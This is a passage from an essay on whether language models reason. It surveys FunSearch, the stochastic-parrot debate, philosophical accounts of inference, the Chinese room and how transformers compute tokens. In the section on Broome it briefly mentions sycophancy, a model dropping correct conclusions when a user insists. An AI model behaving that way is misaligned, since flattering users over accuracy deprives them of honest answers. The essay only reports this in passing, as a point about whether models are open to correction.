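The psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that creative thought works in a similar way, by blind variation and selective retention. "Blind" means that the thinker doesn't know beforehand which ideas will work. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, makes this more exact with three numbers between 0 and 1. They are the probability p that a thinker comes up with an idea, its usefulness u, and the thinker's prior knowledge of that usefulness, v. The creativity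 of the idea is then

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v).

A cook who salts the soup might have p = 0.9, u = 1 and v = 0.9, so c = 0.01. If he adds a little coffee on a whim and it tastes delicious, he might have p = 0.1, u = 1 and v = 0, so c = 0.9. He learned that coffee improves the soup by tasting it rather than by inference, and tasting is hardly reasoning. To test a philosophical idea, though, a thinker usually has to work out whether it survives objections, which looks much more like reasoning.

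Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for what such processes produce. He liked to compare a termite mound with Gaudí's church in Barcelona, the Sagrada Família, which it can closely resemble. There are good reasons for the mound's design, but no termite has a plan, whereas Gaudí had plans and could explain them. A machine's argument could be like the mound if its premises support its conclusion but the machine never took them to support it. One such argument would be enough to establish the weaker version of the separation claim.

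Evolution gives less support to the stronger version, on which the producer also takes no intermediate steps. Each generation inherits what earlier ones accumulated. If genes have content, then later steps in evolution depend on the content of earlier ones, so evolution reasons in the thin sense. This mainly shows how little the thin sense requires. But the example also suggests that a process can hardly produce good designs reliably without intermediate steps, unless something else has taken them in advance, as Block's programmers did.

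### Programs that propose and check

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, combined a language model with an automatic checker. One of the problems it worked on resembles the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, with three options for each, which makes 81 cards. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, they are all alike or all different. The largest collection that contains no set has 20 cards. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection without a set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512.

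It worked roughly as follows:

1. Researchers wrote a program that builds a collection one card at a time, in order of priority, and skips any card that would complete a set. They left open the rule that determines the priorities.
2. FunSearch picked a couple of earlier rules, favouring those with high scores, and put them in a prompt.
3. The language model wrote a new rule as computer code.
4. The checker ran the code. It threw out rules that failed to run and scored the others by the size of the collection they built.
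5. FunSearch stored the new rule with its score and went back to picking rules for the next prompt.

A typical run took around a million proposals, and most were useless. The checker could identify a good one regardless of how it was produced. Any two cards determine the one card that would complete a set with them, so a program can go through all 130,816 pairs in a collection of 512 cards and confirm that the collection never contains the third card.

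The language model could have been guessing throughout, but the system as a whole still reasoned in the thin sense, because each new rule built on earlier ones and the checker calculated its scores step by step. Some of its output was also illuminating, at least mathematically. The researchers noticed a symmetry in a program that FunSearch had written for a related problem, and used that symmetry to find better solutions. They could spot it because FunSearch searched for short programs that people can read. A bare list of 512 cards would probably have taught them much less.

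Google DeepMind announced FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and revises whole programs instead of a single rule. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then took 49 and came from applying Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice. Later that year, Sakana AI reported that its system ShinkaEvolve had found a record packing of 26 circles in a square after only about 150 proposals. If a model needs 150 attempts instead of a million, the checker has fewer bad proposals to reject because the model has done more of the selecting itself, and it becomes harder to describe the model's proposals as blind.

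### What could check a philosophical argument

Philosophy has no program that scores arguments. In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, a prize-winning essay on automating philosophy, Ruthenis considers the main obstacle to be the lack of formal definitions, and therefore of clear criteria for success. Ruthenis suspects that philosophers work partly by "babble-and-prune", trying out half-random ways of dividing up a subject until one holds up. One test is whether concepts that fit one case also fit the next. Phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly released, had to have positive mass in some materials and negative mass in metals, a good sign that the concept was wrong.

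Philosophers often check general claims against particular cases. Suppose someone proposes that stealing is taking what belongs to someone else. A person who borrows a book does that, so the definition needs "without permission". But someone might pick up the wrong umbrella by mistake, so it also needs "knowingly". Then a passer-by grabs a stranger's rope, pulls a child out of a river and puts the rope back. He took it knowingly and without permission, but few people would call him a thief. A machine could generate thousands of definitions and cases like these, but somebody or something still has to judge that the passer-by isn't a thief. Most people see this without going through steps, so this kind of checking need not involve much reasoning. Judging whether a long argument about property supports its conclusion takes more.

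A proof checker such as Lean cannot judge whether an argument's premises are true. People can, though they are slow and often disagree. A language model is faster but, at least in Cooper and colleagues' tests, less reliable. An unreliable judge becomes a bigger problem as the number of drafts grows, because the search will eventually find a bad argument that the judge accepts.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) shows how this can work with an imperfect checker. Researchers ran Google's Gemini on 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's problems. Gemini first checked its own solutions in ordinary language, and human experts then evaluated those that remained. This left answers to 13 problems. Five seemed to be new solutions by Gemini, and the other eight were published solutions that it had found. The researchers needed the experts to know which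 answers to trust, and mathematicians agree about proofs much more than philosophers do about arguments.

For now, people usually do the checking in philosophy. They have also done much of it in advance, because philosophers, referees and teachers have been discarding bad arguments for centuries, and the training text contains a disproportionate share of the arguments they kept. A model that imitates this text benefits from their selection even if it can't tell good arguments from bad ones itself.

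### Where the reasoning might lie

If a machine produces a good argument other than by luck, someone or something probably reasoned in the process. There are at least six candidates for who or what did the reasoning, and each would leave different evidence.

| Where the reasoning might lie | What would show it |
|---|---|
| The authors of the training text | The argument appears in that text, or a model trained without the relevant works no longer produces it |
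| The trainers | Their sample responses or corrections contain the argument or its pattern, and the model produces it only after posttraining |
| The prompter | The argument disappears when someone who doesn't know the subject writes the prompt |
| The person who selects | The discarded drafts are much worse, and someone who doesn't know the subject can't pick out the good one |
| The reader | Competent readers who restate the argument separately come up with different arguments |
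| The model | Changing one of its intermediate steps changes the conclusion as the argument requires |

More than one of these can be true at once. Chalmers, for example, is a good candidate for both selector and reader of GPT-3's passage about Bob. The cheapest tests are to publish every draft and to have a stranger write the prompt. Retraining a large model without one philosopher's works would cost far more. The test for the model itself requires experiments on its steps, which researchers have begun.

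We can't credit a model's argument to the writers of its training text just because they supplied the premises. When Block's machine makes a pun, the programmers can say that their colleague Jones thought of it. But suppose a model takes one premise from a book on promises and another from an article on memory, and draws a conclusion that neither author considered. Either the model reasoned to that conclusion, or a process that isn't reasoning combined the premises in a way that a reader can follow.

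### The stochastic parrot

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors made the best-known case for the latter possibility in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). The paper is mostly about the costs and biases of large models, but its title comes from its claim that a language model haphazardly stitches together sequences of words it has observed, according to probabilities and "without any reference to meaning".

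If this is right, it supports the premise that the models don't reason. Critics of machine philosophy usually use it to attack the other premise, that some outputs are illuminating. But they would also need to show that recombined text can't illuminate anyone, which is false. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical articles reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, which causes numb, cold fingers, tend to have viscous blood. Apparently nobody had connected the two findings. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a later trial gave the idea some support.

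Swanson was reasoning, but a machine that shuffled sentences could have put the same two findings next to each other, and a doctor who saw them together might have drawn the conclusion. But a million sentences make about 500 billion pairs, most of them rubbish, so the doctor would never have reached the useful one. Recombination can produce insight, but it can do so reliably only if something selects among the combinations. "Haphazardly" is therefore the weakest part of the parrot claim when people apply that claim to models that usually write sensible paragraphs.

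Evidence can partly settle how much the models merely copy. Millière and Buckner accept that models can reproduce long stretches of their training text, but argue that they also blend learned patterns flexibly into new outputs. Addition provides a simple test. There are about 8 × 10¹⁵ ways to pair two eight-digit numbers, while PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, learned from 3.6 trillion tokens. A model that correctly adds pairs chosen at random can't have copied most of the answers. This refutes the idea that such a model only stitches together sequences it has seen, but it doesn't refute the claim about meaning, since a cash register can add too.

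The evidence is less clear for philosophy. In *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, Noichl tested several models in 2024 and found them largely capable of reproducing and adapting existing text. They struggled to apply a pattern of argument to an unfamiliar subject, and when he had them debate each other, they mostly repeated commonplaces. These models are old, and he was already cautious about predicting what later models couldn't do. As an example of their odd weaknesses, he wrote that they couldn't reliably tell him which European countries start with a Q. When he had o1-preview, a newer model, check the finished essay for typos, it flagged the example as misleading because no European country starts with a Q. This is weak evidence against copying, since the model may have encountered the trick question before, but Noichl did learn something about his essay from the response.

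## Philosophical accounts of reasoning and whether language models meet them

Right answers alone don't show that a language model reasons. To decide whether it does, one needs to know what else reasoning takes, and philosophers disagree about this even in very simple cases. Suppose a girl on a beach sees a stranded animal and thinks:

1. All whales are mammals.
2. This is a whale.
3. So this is a mammal.

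A boy next to her thinks "whale" and then "mammal" because a picture book he knows well prints the two words side by side. He ends up with the same correct thought. But if a lifeguard told them that the animal was not a whale, the girl would lose her reason for believing 3, while the boy would probably think "mammal" again when he heard "whale". Most accounts of reasoning try to explain what the girl does that the boy doesn't.

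### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012) starts from a similarly ordinary case. He recalls that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, concludes that they are wet and chooses his shoes accordingly. Psychologists often distinguish a fast, automatic System 1 from a slow, effortful System 2. The rain inference is quick, like System 1 thinking, but it is also something a person consciously does, like System 2 thinking. Boghossian calls it "System 1.5" and wants to explain reasoning at this level and above.

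His main requirement is the taking condition, that inferring involves "the thinker taking his premises to support his conclusion" and drawing the conclusion because of that (quoted in Hlobil, *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*). The girl meets this condition and the boy doesn't, because one of his thoughts merely triggers the other. An inference that meets the condition is reasoning in the full sense. The premises don't have to be true or even support the conclusion, as long as the thinker takes them to support it.

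Boghossian uses "inference" to mean reasoning with beliefs, so a model without beliefs could not infer anything in his sense. Millière and Buckner describe a wide range of views on whether models have beliefs. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that models answer questions, and that answering a question requires beliefs and intentions. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein are more cautious. They think models have internal states that represent the world, but that these may not be beliefs, partly because a model's answers vary with the wording of the prompt.

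The philosopher Crispin Wright (2012) suggests separating inference in general from coming to a conclusion, which would make belief less important to inference. Someone who is sure that an animal is a shark can still infer that it would be a mammal if it were a whale, without believing that it is either. Philosophers often do this in thought experiments. A model might therefore infer without believing its premises or its conclusions, but it would have to take the premises to support the conclusions. Writing "This is a whale, so it must be a mammal" doesn't show that it does, because it could have learned to put "so" in such places without taking anything to support anything.

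The condition is demanding for people too. Boghossian later accepted that quick inferences like the one about rain seem to involve no explicit state of taking, although an adult could form the thought if asked. He also discusses Jack, a child who sees Jill's bicycle during a game of hide and seek. Few people would deny that Jack can infer something from the bicycle, but he has probably never thought about whether one claim supports another. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition can't account for all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference, and that we can understand inference without it.

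### Achilles and the Tortoise

A bigger problem for the taking condition comes from a three-page dialogue that Lewis Carroll published in 1895, *What the Tortoise said to Achilles*. Carroll's own example is about the sides of a triangle, but Epoché Magazine's *What's Wrong with Lewis Carroll's Tortoise* restates the puzzle in the form "All As are Bs, and this is an A", which fits the whale. The Tortoise accepts 1 and 2 and asks why he must accept 3. Achilles asks him to accept one more statement:

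4. If 1 and 2 are true, 3 must be true.

The Tortoise is happy to accept 4 but still doesn't accept 3. So Achilles adds another:

5. If 1, 2 and 4 are true, 3 must be true.

The Tortoise accepts this as well, and asks what would happen if he still refused to accept 3. Achilles replies that Logic would take him by the throat. But every statement Achilles adds is only another premise, and the Tortoise can accept any number of premises without drawing the conclusion.

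Suppose that the girl's taking 1 and 2 to support 3 consists in her believing 4. She then has to infer 3 from 1, 2 and 4, and the taking condition applies to that inference too, so she must also believe 5, and so on without end. If she adds no thought to the premises, it is hard to see how her step differs from the boy's. Boghossian has suggested that taking might be an intellectual intuition, a kind of seeing that the premises support the conclusion. This may stop the regress, but it doesn't explain very well why an intuition should get her to 3 when a belief couldn't.

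The regress matters for the separation claim because if nobody can meet the taking condition, nobody has ever reasoned in the full sense. Every good philosophy book would then be an example of illumination without full reasoning. The weaker version of the claim would be true, but it would apply to people as much as to machines. To make the claim interesting, its defender needs an account of reasoning that people satisfy.

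### Following a rule

John Broome offers one in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013). On his account, the girl works on the contents of her beliefs by following a rule, roughly "from 'All Fs are Gs' and 'This is an F', derive 'This is a G'". Following the rule means that she is disposed to make such steps and to have them seem right to her, while remaining open to correction. Broome also holds that a reasoner thinks the premises imply the conclusion, as Nes notes in *Sense of Natural Meaning in Conscious Inference*. But the rule is something she does, so it is not another premise for the Tortoise to write down.

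Saul Kripke pointed out in his book on Wittgenstein that a disposition doesn't always reveal which rule somebody is following. If a model draws the right conclusion about whales, dogs and thousands of other familiar animals, it might be following the general rule, or it might have many separate habits that agree with the rule in all these cases. Millière and Buckner describe this difference using Nicholas Shea's notion of a content-specific transition, which depends on what the particular thoughts are about, as when "Curiosity killed the" leads to "cat". A transition that uses the same procedure for whales, sharks and invented creatures is not content-specific. Transformers have learned such general procedures in small formal tasks, but it is less clear how far ordinary language models rely on them.

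On Broome's account, a step in reasoning must seem right to the reasoner as well as follow a general rule. Nobody knows whether anything seems right or wrong to a language model. A model may withdraw a conclusion when a user objects, but this does not show that it is open to correction, because a sycophantic model also withdraws correct conclusions if the user insists.

Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum drop the requirement that anything seem right. They call the basic form of inference a bare inferential transition. It requires thoughts with a language-like structure and a rule, built into the mind, that applies to those thoughts because of their structure. Thinkers don't have to be aware of the rule. They can have it and still make frequent mistakes, because it describes what they would do if nothing interfered.

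Cameron Buckner, Millière's co-author, sets even weaker requirements for reasoning because he wants to include animals. Lions don't usually hunt giraffes, whose kicks are dangerous, but some lions in the Selous Game Reserve have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. On Buckner's account, a lioness makes an inference when she recognises a new situation as one of this kind by judging how similar it is to earlier cases. Language models probably do something like this, since they handle many new situations by their resemblance to familiar ones in ways that copying can't explain. The boy on the beach still doesn't qualify, because he responds to a word whatever the situation.

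### Reasoning as a way to persuade others

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could justify themselves to others and persuade them. Most inferences are intuitive and don't involve thinking about reasons. On this view, the girl concludes that the animal is a mammal without reasoning, and starts to reason only when the boy says it looks like a fish and she searches for something that will convince him.

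This account predicts that people examine other people's arguments more carefully than their own. In a 2016 experiment, Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues had participants give arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then showed them some of their own arguments as if they were someone else's. More than half of the participants who didn't notice the trick rejected their own argument.

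Language models fit Mercier and Sperber's account much better than Boghossian's. If a model settles on an answer and then writes a chain of thought to justify it, the chain isn't reasoning in the thin sense, because the answer doesn't depend on it. But Mercier and Sperber think that much human reasoning also comes after the conclusion. Posttraining also resembles the origin they propose for reasoning, since the people who rank a model's answers presumably favour convincing justifications. Still, a reasoner has to recognise good reasons as well as produce them, and the models that Cooper and colleagues tested were worse than people at recognising them.

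On this account, an illuminating essay that a model wrote to defend a conclusion it reached by habit could still be a product of reasoning. A philosopher who accepts the account might therefore deny the separation claim in this case, where Boghossian would accept it.

### An argument that ChatGPT does not think

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, don't need to decide between these accounts, because they argue that ChatGPT doesn't think at all. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, set out the argument for language models in general. Applied to ChatGPT, it is:

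- R1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
- R2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
- So ChatGPT does not think.

The argument is valid, since its premises imply that if ChatGPT were a thinker, it would be both rational and not rational. Here, a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct. An inference is correct if its starting beliefs entail the conclusion or are evidence for it.

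The case for R2 is that ChatGPT has evidence only about words. It has learned how often "mammal" appears near "whale", and a fact about words seems the wrong kind of evidence for a conclusion about animals. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) similarly contrasts a person who sees smoke and infers a real fire with a model that often continues "smoke" with "fire" because the two words frequently occur together as cause and effect.

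But facts about words can be good evidence about the world. A reader who had never seen a whale but noticed that encyclopaedias consistently call whales mammals would have an excellent reason to believe it, because the people who write encyclopaedias usually know. Millière and Buckner object that models may also represent things outside language, in which case the models' premises need not be about words. They add that the argument, even if it works, does not rule out that models think about words. A being that reasoned well only about words might still write something illuminating about them, and much of philosophy is about words.

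R1 is a claim about thinkers by and large, so the mistakes that psychologists have found in human reasoning don't refute it. To argue for R1, Stoljar and Zhang imagine a being whose beliefs never support any of its other beliefs. They say it would be better to assume that this being is not a thinker than that it is such an irrational one.

Gottlieb and colleagues reject R1 with an argument of their own:

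1. Anyone who is being irrational is making incorrect inferences.
2. Anyone who is making incorrect inferences is making inferences.
3. Anyone who is making inferences is thinking.
4. So anyone who is being irrational is thinking.

They defend the second step at length. A maths teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's homework still counts it as an inference. On Boghossian's account, someone who wrongly takes the premises to support the conclusion has also made an inference, because they still take the premises to support it, much as someone who sees a straight stick as bent still sees the stick. On Buckner's account, the lioness still makes an inference even if the sand is slightly too shallow to trap the giraffe and she gets kicked.

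This argument does less damage to R1 than intended. Stoljar and Zhang can accept all four statements. If every irrational being thinks, and every thinker is rational, it follows that no being is irrational in most of its inferences, which is roughly what they believe. The student isn't a counterexample because he presumably makes many correct inferences too. Refuting R1 requires a thinker who gets most inferences wrong, and it is unclear whether there could be one. But saying that it would be "better to assume" there isn't one is not a strong reason to believe R1.

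### Thinking by association

The more original proposal in Gottlieb and colleagues' paper is that a mind could think without making inferences. Its thoughts would follow one another purely by association, as the boy's do. Such a mind would be neither rational nor irrational, just as a stone is neither, because it makes no inferences. Gottlieb and colleagues don't claim that language models have thoughts, only that if models think, they probably think only in this way.

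They distinguish an association from an inference by what can change it. Suppose you eat lutefisk, a Scandinavian dish of dried fish soaked in lye, and then vomit. The smell will make you feel sick for some time, even if you learn that somebody had poisoned the otherwise harmless fish. Two things can weaken the association: extinction, in which you repeatedly smell lutefisk without getting sick, and counterconditioning, in which you come to associate the smell with something of the opposite value, such as a pleasant experience. An inference, by contrast, should respond to reasons. So if only extinction and counterconditioning can directly change a transition between two thoughts, the transition is probably associative.

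Gottlieb and colleagues then consider ways of changing a model's behaviour. A model trained only on the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" continues "sleep" with "furiously". Further training on Wikipedia weakens this link until the model writes something like "peacefully", which they classify as extinction. If people give low marks to the reply "That's a stupid question", training makes the model stop giving it, which they classify as counterconditioning. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random, also changes a model's behaviour but doesn't target any particular transition. They compare this to putting electrodes in someone's brain, which could disrupt inferences and associations alike.

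In a conversation, a model given the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, and 3 and 7 will pair 4 with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this looks more like learning than association, but they reply that the network's weights don't change during a conversation. If a model's beliefs are stored in its weights, a sentence the user types can't become one of its beliefs, and so can't be the model's own reason for anything.

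This is the weakest step in Gottlieb and colleagues' argument. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of events, but he could still hold a conversation. If someone had told him that all whales were mammals and that the animal on the beach was a whale, he could surely have concluded that the animal was a mammal, even though he would soon have forgotten it. Making an inference only requires holding the premises in mind for a moment. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count momentary judgements as thoughts, and a model might have those during a conversation without any change to its weights.

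However, their proposal does reveal a gap in a common argument for the other side. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that once we see that language models don't simply parrot their training data, we need little further argument to conclude that they make inferences. But an associative mind could also do more than parrot, by moving from one idea to another in an order nobody had written down, without inferring anything.

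It might even produce a philosophical insight that way. Many people say that criminals pay their debt to society by going to prison. Suppose a model associates punishment with debts, and debts with the fact that a friend can pay them for you, and writes, "If punishment pays a debt, could a friend serve the sentence?" Most people think a friend couldn't, so a reader who has always thought of punishment as paying a debt could learn a good deal from this question. It gives her an objection to her view, even though the model never took it to be one.

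A purely associative mind would usually support only the weaker version of the separation claim, for two reasons. First, Gottlieb and colleagues assume that an association can link UNSCRUPULOUS with LAWYER without amounting to the claim that lawyers are unscrupulous, so it is unclear how associations alone would turn "punishment", "debt" and "friend" into a well-formed question, let alone a five-page argument. Second, the model went from punishment to debts and then to friends, with each step depending on the content of the one before, which is already reasoning in the thin sense.

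### Understanding as labour

In *The Thoughts The Civilized Keep*, Vallor objects to GPT-3 on different grounds, arguing that understanding is a lasting labour that cannot be done in a single act, however clever. People build connections between their ideas and the world, repair them when they fail, and do much of this together. GPT-3 could not do this work over time because it started every task afresh, and Vallor compares it to someone who reaches the flanks of Mount Everest by catapult.

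Vallor's main example is the essay on machine consciousness that Millière prompted GPT-3 to write. She says GPT-3 reversed its position every few sentences. A person writing such an essay has to gradually build a position that can withstand their other ideas and other people's questions. Vallor also argues that a new father singing an out-of-tune version of the lullaby his mother sang to him understands what a lullaby is for, while a songbird mimicking one does not.

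An obvious objection is that someone who reaches Everest by catapult has still reached Everest. Labour might be only the usual way people come to understand something, rather than what understanding is. Some AI researchers define understanding as competence at solving problems in a given environment, but Vallor thinks this confuses understanding with one of its effects. Her better answer is that the catapulted person will be lost on the next slope, as GPT-3 was after a few sentences. That answer is weaker now that leading models can maintain a position through a long essay. However, she expected machines to become more stable and did not think this would show that they understood.

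Long chains of thought matter to her argument because a reasoning model can draft a position, detect a conflict with an earlier claim and revise the position before answering. If the answer depends on those revisions, this process resembles the work she describes far more than GPT-3's instant essay did. But it lasts only minutes, and the model starts its next conversation with the same weights.

Since 2024, OpenAI has let ChatGPT save notes about its users, and later versions can also draw on past conversations. A program adds the relevant text to the prompt, so an objection that a user made in March can affect an answer about lying in June. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that when Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, relies on a notebook to find his way to a museum, the notebook is part of his memory. If they are right, saved text could give a model at least some of the history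 that GPT-3 lacked, even if the model is only reading about its past.

A model with chains of thought and memory would still not meet the part of Vallor's account that concerns living with others. She describes understanding as shared work through which people maintain a common world of "beings, things, times and places". A model that remembers a user's objections is taking part in a conversation, but it is much less clear that it has a stake in maintaining that world. Chains of thought and memory therefore weaken her claim that machines have no history, but they do not weaken this part of her argument.

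Even if Vallor is right about the system that produces a text, readers can do the labour of understanding themselves. She accepts that GPT-3 reproduces real features of the way people express thought, although it has no thoughts to express. She also considers a future in which unthinking machines come up with new scientific hypotheses. Someone who worked on such a hypothesis for a month could come to understand something that neither they nor the machine understood before.

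### The Chinese room

In 1980, John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he puts together replies by looking up the characters by shape and following the rules. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are corresponding with a native speaker. If they asked whether a whale is a mammal, he would give a sensible answer without knowing that the question was about whales.

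Searle used the room to support the third step of this argument:

1. Computer programs work by manipulating symbols according to their form.
2. Minds have thoughts that mean something.
3. Manipulating symbols according to their form is not enough for meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

According to the best-known reply, Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole system of man, rules and boxes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, throw away the boxes and work outdoors, and that he would then be the whole system but still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say this doesn't show that the process he carries out doesn't understand Chinese, just as the fact that a neuron doesn't understand English doesn't show that the person can't.

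Another reply puts the program in a robot with cameras and arms to connect its symbols with the things they stand for. Searle objected that the cameras would only deliver more symbols. Millière and Buckner report a proposal for language models that doesn't require a body. In it, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states can come to represent the world if posttraining selects them because they help to produce factually accurate answers. On this view, the man in the room lacks a suitable history of training.

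Nobody wrote a language model's rule book. To act as GPT-3, Searle would have to do roughly 175 billion multiplications for each token, one per weight. At one a second, without sleep, a single token would take him about 5,500 years. This doesn't refute his argument, which doesn't depend on speed, but it raises the question of how much we can learn by imagining what the process would be like for him. *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) considers Searle's argument still a strong case that human thought is more than computation.

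If Searle is right, his Chinese room would support the weaker version of the separation claim. The room could produce an illuminating Chinese essay on free will even though nothing in it took any premise to support the essay's conclusion. The room would not support the stronger version, because following the rules takes many steps, and later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

### Where the dispute stands

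Millière and Buckner conclude that the case that language models reason is weak on accounts that require a person's attitudes and endorsement. They see increasing evidence that transformers can meet the requirement of accounts that ask only for the right kind of transition between structured representations, in principle if not always in practice. The premise that the models did not reason is therefore fairly plausible on Boghossian's account of reasoning and probably false on Buckner's. The table shows whether the leading models of 2026 appear to meet each account's requirement, not whether the account is correct.

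| Account | What it requires | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boghossian, on inference | Taking the premises to support the conclusion, and concluding because of that | Undecided | Philosophers dispute whether models have beliefs, and a written "so" doesn't show that the model takes anything to support anything |
| Broome, on reasoning | Following a rule whose steps seem right, while staying open to correction | Undecided | Models may follow general rules, but nobody knows whether anything seems right to them |
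| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, on basic inference | Language-like thoughts and a built-in rule that responds to their structure | Undecided | Transformers can learn general procedures, but it is disputed whether their representations have the right structure |
| Buckner, on the minimum for inference | Flexible judgements based on similarity to earlier cases | Met | Models deal with many new cases in ways that copying can't explain |
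| Mercier and Sperber, on reasoning | Producing and judging reasons in order to justify and persuade | Undecided | Models produce reasons easily, but those tested so far judged philosophical objections less well than people |
| Stoljar and Zhang, on thinking | Mostly correct inferences | Undecided | It depends on whether a model's evidence is only about words, and whether such evidence can support conclusions about the world |
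| Gottlieb and colleagues, on associative thinking | Thoughts about the world that lead to one another by association | Undecided | They assume that models have such thoughts and do not argue for it |
| Vallor, on understanding | Lasting work, shared with others, on a common world | Unmet | Chains of thought and stored memory provide some continuity, but no clear stake in a shared world |
| Searle, on understanding | Something more than running a program | Unmet | A language model is a program, so only a flaw in his argument would help it |

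## How a language model's structure differs from a human mind's

Searle's argument applies to every program, but other critics point to particular features of language models. A model has no body, its weights don't change during a conversation, and information passes through its network in only one direction. Human brains differ in all these ways, so people often conclude that a system built this way can't reason. Whether that follows depends on what each difference stops a model from doing.

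### How a transformer computes one token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. Suppose GPT-3 has to continue "The whale surfaced because it". The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector (list of numbers) learned in training, and adds another vector that encodes the token's position. Each vector has 12,288 numbers, according to OpenAI's paper on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). At this point nothing in the vector for "it" connects the word with the whale.

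Attention makes the connection by moving information between tokens. The model computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector. Roughly speaking, the query describes what a token is looking for, the key describes what it has to offer, and the value is what it passes on. The model compares the query q of "it" with the key kⱼ of each token j, and turns the resulting scores sⱼ into weights αⱼ that add up to 1:

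sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(sᵢ)

Here d is the number of entries in a key. Suppose that the query of "it" is (2, 0, 1, 0), so that √d = 2. With invented numbers, and leaving out "The" and "because", the calculation looks like this:

| Token | Key | q · k | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| whale | (1, 0, 2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| surfaced | (1, 3, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |
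| it | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (2, 2) |

The model multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results, which gives about (6.8, 2.6). Most of this comes from "whale". The model converts the result back to full length and adds it to the vector for "it", which now carries information about the whale. GPT-3 does this 96 times in parallel in each layer, with different queries, keys and values. A token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens.

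The feed-forward step then processes each token's vector separately. In its simplest form, each unit computes a weighted sum, adds a fixed number and outputs the total, or 0 if the total is negative. For example, a unit might subtract the second number from the first and then subtract 3. It would turn (6.8, 2.6) into 1.2 but (2.6, 6.8) into 0, because its output is above 0 only when the first number exceeds the second by more than 3. Each layer of GPT-3 has 49,152 units. The model combines their outputs into another full-length vector and also adds that to the token's vector.

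Attention and the feed-forward step make up one layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with its own weights, and each layer works on the previous one's output. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's vector to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula. "Needed" might get a high probability here, and "triangle" a very low one.

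### How many steps fit into one token

The serial depth of a calculation is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Someone adding up 64 numbers alone does 63 additions, one after another. A team can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. The team also does 63 additions, but the serial depth is only 6 because the additions in each round happen at the same time.

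GPT-3 has 96 layers, so if we count each layer as one step, it computes a token in 96 serial steps. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so it can take up to 96,000 serial steps while writing 1,000 tokens. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that a chain of thought helps because it allows more serial steps than the network's depth otherwise would.

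While computing a new token, a layer can use what the layer below it computed for earlier tokens. But Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that information from a late layer can return to an early one only through the text. A token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 carries at most 16 bits, whereas the vector used to choose it contains thousands of numbers. A model that has worked something out in its last layers therefore has to write it down, often over several tokens, before its early layers can build on it.

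Layers are also a rough unit, since each layer involves many operations in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead count elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. They calculate upper limits of 4,490 sequential operations per token for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models and 11,662 for the largest, though a model may use far fewer. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from Redwood Research, uses a related measure and finds that serial depth per token mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Most of the extra serial steps in reasoning models must therefore come from writing more tokens.

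Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made a similar calculation for the brain in 1982. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, but people can recognise a face in a few hundred milliseconds. So recognising a face can't take more than about 100 neural steps in sequence, and the brain must do a great deal in parallel. This number is close to GPT-3's 96 layers only by coincidence, because a neuron's response and a layer's computation are very different. But the comparison suggests producing a single token is more like a glance than a train of thought. At five milliseconds a step, a minute of thinking allows 12,000 steps, which GPT-3 would reach after 125 tokens.

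### What a transformer can compute with and without a chain of thought

Suppose five cups stand in a row, each covering a ball of a different colour. Someone reads out a list of swaps, such as "second and fifth", and asks where all the balls end up. A person can solve this by writing down the order after every swap. Theorists have studied whether a transformer can solve such problems when it has to answer immediately.

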